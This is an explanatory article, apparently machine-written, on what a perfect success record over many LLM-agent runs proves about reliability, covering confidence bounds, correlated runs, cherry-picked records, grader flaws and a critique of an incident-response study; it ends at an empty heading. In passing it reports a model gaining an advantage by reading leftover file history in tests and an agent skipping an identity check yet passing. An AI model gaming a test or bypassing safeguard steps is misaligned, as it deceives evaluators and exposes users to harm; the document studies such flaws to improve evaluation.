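# What a 100% success rate over hundreds of LLM-agent runs does and does not establish about reliability

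## What it means to say that an agent pipeline never failed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text. An agent pipeline is a larger program in which one or more LLMs choose actions, call software tools and pass results on until a task ends. Companies use agent pipelines to fix bugs, answer customers and move data between systems. Each execution of the pipeline, from request to final result, is called a run. Developers test a pipeline before they rely on it, and some report a perfect record, meaning that no run counted as a failure. How much confidence that record justifies depends on what happened inside the runs, who or what marked them, and how closely they match the work the pipeline will do later.

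### Why the same request can end differently

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the core of an agent as a loop. A program assembles a context from the user's goal, the conversation so far, any documents it has fetched and a list of available tools. The model generates text from that context. The program parses the text as an action, such as a database query, carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The paper's running example is a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute, with tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund and escalating the case to a person.

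Chance enters when the model picks a token. For each candidate $i$ the model computes a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and concentrates them on the top candidate when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with four candidate actions, treating each as a single token. At $T=1$ the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates with 0.202, asks a clarifying question with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. So roughly one call in fifty denies the request, and there is about an 82% chance that ten runs would include no denial. A single different token may change the tool call, and therefore the data it returns and every step that follows.

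Setting the temperature to zero usually doesn't make every run identical, even though the program then always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

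The cause was traffic on the server. A server processes many requests together in a batch, whose size changes with load and affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order can change the last digits of a score, and those digits determine which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. When the code kept the order fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, but the server ran more slowly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still starts from the fact that a request can yield different text when processed alone than when processed in a batch.

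These small differences can grow over the course of an agent's run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software issues, ten times for each of twelve set-ups, or 60,000 runs in all. With nothing changed between repetitions, the share of issues solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation. Two runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Scores on a single task can vary much more than averages over 500. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

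Some of the variation comes from sources other than the model, such as a changed database row, a web service timeout, or an error that triggers a fallback path. Repeated runs are useful only to the extent that they can differ. Ten runs of a fully deterministic pipeline on frozen data would provide no more information than one.

### The harness, the grader and an invented claim

The harness is the software that starts the runs, supplies the tools, handles errors and collects the marks. It calls a grader, which may be code, another model or a person, to mark each run as a success or a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks only the statement will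 sometimes give a false pass, marking a failed run as a success. If nothing in the run raised an error, the false pass is also a silent failure.

Every type of grader has weaknesses. Code is fast and repeatable but may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Models can grade free text, but their marks vary and someone has to calibrate them against human judgment. Experts are slow and expensive. Anthropic reports a case where grading errors lowered an agent's score. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive program around the model, the score was 95%. Flaws in the test setup can also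 help an agent. In some internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the file history left behind by earlier runs.

Someone investigated the CORE-Bench score because it was so low. A perfect score doesn't raise the same suspicion, which is a good reason to follow Anthropic's rule of not trusting any score until someone has read some of the transcripts.

In a hypothetical example, a company reports that its refund pipeline succeeded in all 300 runs of a test. The test ran each of 30 configurations ten times. A configuration is one combination of the settings that vary, which here are five kinds of request, three prompt wordings and two models.

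To get from that report to trust in the pipeline takes four inferences:

1. The recorded successes were real.
2. The true failure rate under the tested conditions is low.
3. The tested conditions resemble use.
4. The failures that remain are rare and mild enough to accept.

Any one of the four can be false while the other three are true. If the grader passed two runs in which no money reached the customer, the record is false, but a pipeline with two harmless failures in 300 runs may still be good.

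Or suppose the grader was right every time and the company was lucky. The company wanted fewer than one failure in 1,000 runs, but the pipeline fails on average once in 200. It would still have about a 22% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. The 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, is about 1%. The second inference is therefore wrong, but the fourth can still hold if a clerk reviews every payout, because the failures may then do no damage.

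The third does not hold if, for example, the test used a copy of the order database that always responded immediately, while the live database sometimes locks or times out. The fourth may not hold even for a pipeline that fails only once in 10,000 runs, both in testing and in use, if that one failure wipes the order history.

The 300 runs are still strong evidence that the company's pipeline doesn't fail often on the cases it tried. If the marks are sound and the runs independent, a pipeline that fails one time in 20 has about one chance in five million of passing all 300.

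### Reliability in the engineering sense

Engineers use "reliable" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the American national standard, which defines reliability as the probability that software operates without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, adopts a very similar international definition.

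For a system that acts only on request, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant, the natural unit is the demand rather than the hour. An agent pipeline is usually like that, so the period is a number of runs. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that the next $n$ runs all succeed is

$$R(n) = (1-p)^n$$

If a pipeline fails on 0.1% of runs, it has about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure and about a 37% chance of completing 1,000. If it handled 1,000 refund requests a day, a little more than one day in three would pass without a failure. A claim that a pipeline is reliable therefore has to specify a period.

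It has no answer without the conditions either. Engineers describe these with an operational profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions that the system will meet in use, with their frequencies. If type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the work and fails with probability $p_i$, the overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

In the 300-run test, every configuration had the same weight, 1/30. Suppose 29 of them never fail and one fails 20% of the time. The failure rate over the test mix is then below 0.7%, and the weak configuration has about an 11% chance of passing all ten of its runs. If 40% of real customers send that kind of request, the failure rate in use is 8%. The rate is higher only because the weak configuration has more weight in use than in the test, since the pipeline is the same and the grader made no mistakes.

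According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They also say the evidence holds only for the exact system that produced it, so changing a prompt, model or tool means retesting whatever the change affects. The test behind the invented claim used two models. If the company deploys only one of them, only 150 of the 300 runs tested the system its customers will use.

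Researchers disagree about how well the classical definition fits agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that it does not yet transfer directly, because failure is ambiguous when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route, the range of possible requests is open-ended, and the surrounding software and data keep changing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues concede part of this by limiting their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory and tool use make outcomes depend on one another. The difficulty seems much worse for a general assistant than for one that only handles refunds, since a company can count what its customers ask for and define a correct refund. The classical number is worth estimating for a pipeline that narrow.

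### Four dimensions, and what a success rate touches

While the formal definition remains out of reach for many agents, Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring four things that recur in the standards for aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. (In their own measurements of 15 models, reliability improved far less than accuracy did.)

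A system is consistent if it behaves the same way when nothing has changed. An airline agent that approves a refund request in three tries out of five and denies the identical request in the other two is inconsistent. To measure the consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues compute $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ for each task, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, and average over tasks. The airline agent scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds ten times out of ten scores 1, and so does one that fails all ten times, because both get the same outcome every time.

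A perfect record is strongest as evidence of consistency. The 300-run claim earns the maximum score, and Rabanser and colleagues grant that an agent with 100% accuracy is trivially consistent. But the company has observed 100% accuracy only in a sample. A configuration that succeeds 90% of the time, with a true consistency of 0.64, passes ten runs out of ten about 35% of the time. One or two of the 30 configurations could easily be like that, but it is extremely unlikely that all 30 are. The count of successes also doesn't measure two other parts of consistency, whether the agent takes similar steps each time and whether it uses similar amounts of computing.

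Robustness here means holding up when conditions change. For example, a flight database might start returning its fields in a different order and writing "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". A robust agent would still find the right departure time. The measure is the success rate under the change divided by the success rate without it, so it requires runs under both conditions. The invented test has such runs for only one kind of change, the wording of the prompt, and covers only three wordings. No run included a broken tool or an altered data format, so the 300 successes give no information about how the agent would handle either.

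Predictability concerns whether the system's confidence tracks its results. Rabanser and colleagues describe a code-review agent whose warnings, issued at 90% confidence, are right only 55% of the time. A team that blocks changes because of those warnings will block many good ones. One of their measures is how often a successful run carried higher confidence than a failed run. It is undefined for a perfect record because it divides by the number of failures. The company cannot tell from 300 clean runs whether its pipeline recognises its own mistakes and hands them to a person, or reports every mistake as a success.

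The last dimension, safety, is how much harm failures cause. Two file-management agents may both complete 80% of their tasks, while one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes shared documents. A perfect record contains no failures whose severity could be examined, so it gives almost no direct support to the fourth inference. The transcripts can still help, because a run may break a rule and succeed anyway. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly for its rightful owner but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered the booking reference. A grader that checks only the booking will pass that run, but the same shortcut would let a stranger who guessed the reference change the booking.

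## How low a failure rate a run of successes can support

Even if all 300 successes in the hypothetical refund test were real, they would be consistent with many failure rates. For example, a pipeline that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would still succeed in all 300 about three times in four. We can only work out which failure rates would make 300 straight successes unlikely.

### The bound after zero failures

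For independent runs with failure rate $p$, the chance of $n$ clean ones, $(1-p)^n$, shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which it has shrunk to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. A pipeline with a higher failure rate would complete 300 runs without a failure less than one time in 20. The 95% means that a tester who always computes bounds this way, using the matching formula when there are failures, will get a bound below the true failure rate in at most 5% of tests. It does not mean that this pipeline has a 95% chance of failing less than 0.99% of the time, because that probability also depends on how likely different failure rates were before the test.

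Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is roughly $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats some of that article's examples, including a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. With only 20 runs, the rule slightly overstates the bound.

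| Clean runs | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| 116 | 2.55% | 2.59% | 3.13% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.00% | 1.22% |
| 600 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.61% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The last column gives the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. This interval allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, so its upper end solves $(1-p)^n = 0.025$. After zero failures the lower end is always zero, which makes the one-sided bound the more natural choice. But for the same 300 runs, the one-sided bound is 0.99% and the two-sided upper end is 1.22%, so testers should state which they used.

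The interval most people learn first, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, doesn't work when a test observes no failures. The observed failure rate $\hat p$ is then 0, so the interval has zero width whether there were three runs or three million. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in an emergency-medicine journal, notes that the common approximations do not apply when a study observes no adverse events, and that such studies often give no interval at all. With one failure in 300 runs, the formula gives a range from −0.3% to 1.0%, which includes impossible negative rates. The exact one-sided upper bound for that result is 1.57%. To bring the bound back to 1% with one failure, the tester would need 473 runs in total.

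Turning the formula round gives the number of clean runs that a target requires, $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. Supporting 99% reliability takes 299 clean runs, 99.9% takes 2,995 and 99.999% takes 299,572. Every additional nine multiplies the work by ten. (All of these figures concern failures that the grader catches, and a grader that misses some of them calls for a higher bound.)

### Forecasting the next runs

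A company about to switch its pipeline on probably cares more about what will happen next than about an upper bound. A Bayesian calculation gives a forecast. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for $p$ that expresses what someone believed before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior is uniform, treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $n$ clean runs the updated distribution is proportional to $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that the next $m$ runs are all clean is

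$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 300 successful runs, the chance that the next 300 also succeed is 301/601, or about one half. If the company handles 1,000 refund requests a day, its chance of getting through the first day without a failure is 23%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern for software that runs continuously. An observer who starts with no useful beliefs about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing. To give it a 50% chance of running a billion hours without failing, the observer must first see it do so for a billion hours.

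The uniform prior gives an upper 95% point of about $3/(n+1)$, practically the same as the rule of three. It is less neutral than this agreement suggests, because it puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, and nobody spends money testing a pipeline they believe to be that bad. Winkler and colleagues show that other supposedly uninformative priors give quite different answers when there are no failures. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, puts extra weight on failure rates near 0% and near 100%. A run with no failures eliminates the weight near 100% and leaves the weight near 0%, so for 300 runs the 95% point is 0.64% instead of 0.99%. Priors that put still more weight at the two ends can bring the 95% point arbitrarily close to zero.

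Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer a prior based on actual knowledge. In their main example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the old dye's known rate. Someone who expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, and thought there was a 95% chance that it was no more than five times as risky, would get a 95% point of 0.11%. Both calculations use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the belief about how similar the dyes are, and 0.11% is wrong if that belief is wrong.

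They also describe a case in which a cautious upper bound understated a risk. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three's upper bound on the test's false-positive rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate implied 5.3%. An upper bound is useful for deciding whether a pipeline meets a limit, but a team budgeting for failed refunds should use the average of the updated distribution.

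A team that can't agree on one prior can do the calculation with several and report the range of answers, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do for the reliability of language models. After a short run without failures, the range will often be wide because there is too little data to outweigh the differences between the priors.

### When 300 runs count as fewer

The refund test ran each of 30 configurations ten times. Runs that share a configuration form a cluster and tend to succeed or fail together. How much this clustering matters depends on what the company wants to claim.

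The bound of about 1.0% applies to the average failure rate over those same 30 configurations, weighted equally, as long as repeated runs are independent. It holds even if the configurations have different failure rates, because for any given average a clean record is most likely when all the rates are equal. A claim about other, similar configurations is harder to support. Each configuration might either always work or always fail, in which case ten repetitions give no more information than one. The company then has 30 observations, and the bound is 9.5%. For any single configuration, it has ten runs and a bound of about 26%.

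Even 30 clusters may be too many, because the configurations cover only five kinds of request. If failures depend mainly on the kind of request, there are only five clusters, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 45%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose a test draws $M$ tasks at random from some population and runs each $N$ times. Write $\rho$ for the agent's success probability on a task and $\tau^2$ for the variance of $\rho$ between tasks. The variance of the average success rate is then

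$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{MN}$$

Extra repetitions reduce only the second term. If 5% of possible configurations always fail, a random set of 30 will include none of them about 21% of the time, whether the company runs each configuration ten times or 10,000. The formula also applies only to randomly chosen tasks. The refund company chose its own tasks, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that more repetitions cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

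Most real tests presumably fall somewhere between full independence and total dependence. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. With $m$ runs per cluster and a correlation $r$ between the outcomes of two runs in the same cluster,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends reporting this number but not using it in the exact formula, since it comes from an approximation about variances. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The two methods compare as follows for the refund test.

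| Correlation $r$ | Effective runs | Bound from effective runs | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Nobody can tell from the clean record which row applies, because correlation shows up as failures bunching in some clusters and not in others. With 300 successes and no failures, the usual estimate of $r$ is zero divided by zero. The company would have to take a value from another source, such as an earlier version of the pipeline that did fail or a harder set of tasks. Otherwise it can assume the worst case and quote 9.5%.

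Even a few failures help in estimating $r$. Kaur discusses a safety test that Anthropic reported for Claude 2 in 2023, which sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced a response that counted as harmful. Treating prompts as the unit gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the failure rate over all 1,640 responses is unknown because Anthropic counted only prompts. Anthropic did mention that about half the responses to one of the four prompts failed, which gives a rough indication of $r$ that a perfect record could not have provided.

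Runs can also depend on earlier runs, for example when one failure corrupts stored data and causes the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study an assessor who isn't sure whether successive runs are independent. In some of their scenarios, the assessor should be less confident after a perfect record than after one with a few failures. A plausible explanation is that a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in long streaks, whereas a perfect record could be a long streak of successes from a system that also has long streaks of failures. They also find that if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, more clean runs eventually lower that confidence. Their companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022),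 adds that in the worst case even a very slight correlation between failures can leave an assessor badly overconfident.

Another kind of dependence arises when an agent keeps its progress from one attempt to the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, where a clean record means that the agent never managed any step. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps every step it has passed, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent would do no better in real use than from the starting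 points the testers prepared.

### Records chosen after the fact

A pipeline that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 runs. If the refund company tests one version and it passes, the record is fairly strong evidence against a failure rate that high. Now suppose the company tests 20 versions, all of which fail 1% of the time, and reports the best. The chance that at least one of them passes all 300 runs is

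$$1-(1-0.049)^{20} \approx 63\%$$

Every run in the report took place, and the grader graded them all accurately. But the result was still more likely than not to occur, even though none of the versions was good.

Restarting the count after each failure has a similar effect. Suppose a developer responds to each failure with a change that doesn't help, then starts again from zero until 300 runs in a row succeed. With a 1% failure rate, this takes about 1,940 runs on average. The developer may believe that each change fixed something and that the earlier runs no longer count. Sometimes this is true, and the final 300 runs are a fair test of a better pipeline, but readers need to know about the earlier runs to judge whether it is.

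A company that counts the versions it tests can correct for having tried several. With 20 versions, it can divide the 5% error allowance by 20 and solve $(1-p)^{300} = 0.0025$, which raises the bound from 1.0% to about 2.0%. It can also test the winning version again on 300 new runs. A version that fails 1% of the time and passed the first test by luck has only the usual 4.9% chance of passing the second. Kaur asks evaluators to publish the target rate, the sampling plan and the rule for passing before the test starts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say of their own certificates that if someone chooses the number of trials or the rule for accepting after seeing results, the combined procedure needs its own error calculation.

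### How far a clean record should move someone's belief

An upper bound treats 5% as a dividing line. A likelihood ratio avoids the line by comparing how probable the result would be under two rival failure rates. Kaur works this out for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, but the mathematics is the same for failed runs. Let $p_1$ be the worse rate and $p_0$ the better one. The ratios for a clean record and for exactly one failure in $n$ runs are

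$$\Lambda_{\text{clean}} = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n}, \qquad \Lambda_{\text{one}} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-1}$$

The new odds on the worse rate are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio. A ratio of 0.1 cuts those odds to a tenth, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio above 1 raises them. If the better rate is the refund company's target of one failure in 1,000 runs and the worse rate is one in 200, the ratio after 300 clean runs is 0.30. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give odds of about 3.3 to 1 on the better one, which is useful but hardly conclusive.

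Kaur's main example has 520 trials, the size of a well-known benchmark called AdvBench, and sets the better rate at half the worse one.

| Worse rate vs better rate | Ratio after a clean record | Ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% vs 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% vs 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% vs 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% vs 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the bottom row, the clean record is almost no evidence, because 520 runs would almost certainly be clean at either rate. A failure is much stronger evidence there, since it is twice as likely at the worse rate. In the top row, the clean record is the stronger evidence. Kaur measures strength by the size of the ratio's logarithm. By that measure, a clean record at 1% is 1.4 times as strong as a single failure. When the better rate is half the worse one, the two are equally strong at a worse rate of about $0.69/n$, which is 0.13% for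 520 runs and 0.23% for 300.

The result is right but easy to misread. Someone running 520 trials would expect about five failures at a 1% failure rate and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single failure is also evidence for the better rate, with a ratio of 0.15. The clean record is stronger evidence there because it has even fewer failures. In the 0.2% row the two results do point in opposite directions, and the clean record is still about three times as strong. It is therefore wrong to say that one failure always outweighs any number of successes. That holds for rare failures. It also holds for the separate claim that a pipeline can fail at all, which one reproduced failure proves and no number of clean runs can disprove.

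Kaur also calculates how many clean trials various standards require.

| Failure rate in question | Clean runs for a 95% bound | Clean runs to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate | Clean runs to shift them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Kaur derives the right standard from the prior odds and from how much worse it is to release a bad system than to delay a good one. If a bad release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, the record has to shift the odds a hundredfold. The refund company's 300 runs don't meet that standard for any row of the table. Kaur notes that a test which bad systems usually fail and good ones usually pass can meet the standard in far fewer trials, so making a test more discriminating may take less work than making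 it longer.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft and nuclear engineers ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a typical flight-control requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so the average wait for one failure would be over 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. They concluded that testing alone could not establish reliability at that level.

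Fixing each failure and testing again doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

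Redundancy may lower the failure rate much less than it would if programs failed independently. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million executions, and the system fails only when two of them fail together. If their failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in a trillion executions. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't show whether joint failures are rare enough in very reliable systems, because they could be common enough to break the requirement and still not appear in a century of tests.

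Most agent pipelines have a much easier target. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could be tested to the one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A pipeline that handles separate requests is closer to that case than to an aircraft. If a refund run takes two minutes, the 300,000 clean runs needed for 99.999% reliability would take more than a year one after another, but about ten hours with 1,000 running at once.

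Prior evidence can reduce the number of clean runs needed. Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor doesn't need a complete prior, only a statement the evidence can justify, such as 50% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement. If the requirement is at most one failure in 1,000 runs and runs are independent, that prior puts half the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the other half just above one in 1,000. The assessor then needs 3,270 clean runs to be 95% confident that the pipeline meets the requirement. Initial confidence of 90% in the one-in-10,000 bound would cut this to 830 runs, and 10% would raise it to 5,710.

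So a strong prior can replace thousands of runs, but it has to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process is enough to justify one. If a team's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini also expected only a modest gain from combining a good process with a long failure-free test. That gain seems too small for requirements like those for aircraft, but it may be enough for a company that wants a failure rate of one in 1,000.

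Proof can also help when combined with sampling, as in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026). The paper's example is a small safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in 0.57% of uses. A solver, a program that checks logical statements automatically, proves that smaller inputs are safe, so all the testing can go into the remaining 0.57%. If 300 runs there are clean, the bound on the failure rate for those inputs is 0.99%, and the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.57% of that, or about one in 17,600. Random testing of the whole program would need more than 52,000 clean runs to match it. In experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, the combination needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The tool handles deterministic programs that do integer arithmetic, so in an agent pipeline it suits the code around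 the model much better than the model itself.

Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. But they wrote that as the number of runs stops being the main constraint, other doubts become the main constraint instead, such as whether the harness and the grader can be trusted.

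## One incident repeated 116 times with the same score

More runs would not fix the main weaknesses of the perfect record reported in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025). The study tests software that advises engineers during computer outages. In one part of its 348 trials, a pipeline of several LLM calls gave "actionable" advice every time, with exactly the same quality score in every run. Drammeh concludes that companies could use such a pipeline as the basis for service-level agreements, which are contracts that promise customers a measurable level of service.

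### What the 348 trials were

No model ran in 116 of the trials. Drammeh instead simulated an engineer reading dashboards by drawing random times around an estimate of 120 seconds. This baseline produced no list of actions, so its quality score was zero by construction.

The other 232 trials used TinyLlama, an open model with about one billion parameters, at temperature 0.7. Half of them made a single call that asked for a diagnosis, a repair plan and a risk assessment together. The other half asked for each in a separate call, one after another, and ordinary code combined the answers. Drammeh calls this version multi-agent, though it is one model with three prompts. The 100% success rate comes from these 116 three-call runs. If the runs were independent, they would support an upper bound of about 2.5% on the failure rate.

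Every run used the same incident. A company has updated its login service from version 2.3.0 to 2.4.0, and 45% of login requests now fail. Database connections are at 85% of capacity. The right response is to go back to version 2.3.0 and check the database connection settings.

| | Single call | Three calls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | 115 | 116 |
| Mean response time | 41.6 s | 40.3 s |
| Standard deviation of time | 17.3 s | 17.3 s |
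| Mean quality score | 0.403 | 0.692 |
| Standard deviation of score | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| Runs scoring above 0.5 | 2 | 116 |

The single-call column omits one run that hung for 4,009 seconds. Because no three-call run hung, Drammeh suggests that splitting the task makes the system more tolerant of faults. One hang is very weak evidence for that, because if all 464 model calls had been equally likely to hang, there would still have been a one in four chance that the one hang occurred in a single-call run.

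### How a run gets 0.692

The quality score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$Q = 0.40\,V + 0.30\,S + 0.30\,R$$

Validity ($V$) is the share of suggested actions that are technically feasible. An action fails only if it contains an impossible value, contradicts itself or includes a malformed command. No action from either version of the pipeline failed.

$S$ is specificity, which code scores by searching each action for text patterns. An action scores 1 if it contains a version number or a command such as kubectl (a tool for managing software on a cluster of servers), 0.67 if it names a service without a version, 0.33 if it names a generic category, and 0 if it is a vague instruction like "check logs".

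Correctness ($R$) compares each action with one reference answer, "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool". An action that contains at least 70% of those nine words scores 1. Lower overlaps score 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25, and anything under 10% scores 0. Specificity and correctness are averages over the actions in a run.

The three-call runs averaged 1.000, 0.557 and 0.417, so

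$$0.40(1.000) + 0.30(0.557) + 0.30(0.417) = 0.400 + 0.167 + 0.125 = 0.692$$

A run passes if its score is above 0.5. Validity alone contributes 0.40, so specificity and correctness together need to add only a little over 0.10 of a possible 0.60. The three-call runs passed with correctness below one half, and they would still have passed with correctness at zero, scoring 0.567.

Bad advice can therefore pass. Suppose a run produced the actions "delete the database using kubectl", "check logs" and "investigate". The first contains a command and shares one word with the reference, and the whole list scores 0.525.

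The score can also be too low. Drammeh prints a sample of three-call output with three actions: return to version 2.3.0 using a named command, check the connection pool, and watch error rates for five minutes. Together they cover everything in the reference answer, and an experienced engineer would probably accept them. But the first two can each match only part of the reference, and the third matches none of it, so deleting the third would raise the score even though it is a sensible precaution.

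The printed rule gives this sample 0.333 for correctness and 0.667 overall, not the published 0.417 and 0.692. If the code splits text at hyphens and full stops as well as at spaces, it produces the published scores, so the error may be only in the description.

Every three-call run scored 0.692, so the pass rate could only have been 0% or 100%. A threshold of 0.6 would also have given 100%, while a threshold of 0.7, which Drammeh elsewhere uses as an example of advice that an operator could carry out immediately, would have given 0%. The 100% therefore adds only the judgment that 0.5 is the right threshold, and no human ratings support that judgment yet. Nobody carried out the advice, so we can't tell from the score whether the login service would have recovered.

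### Why the score might never change

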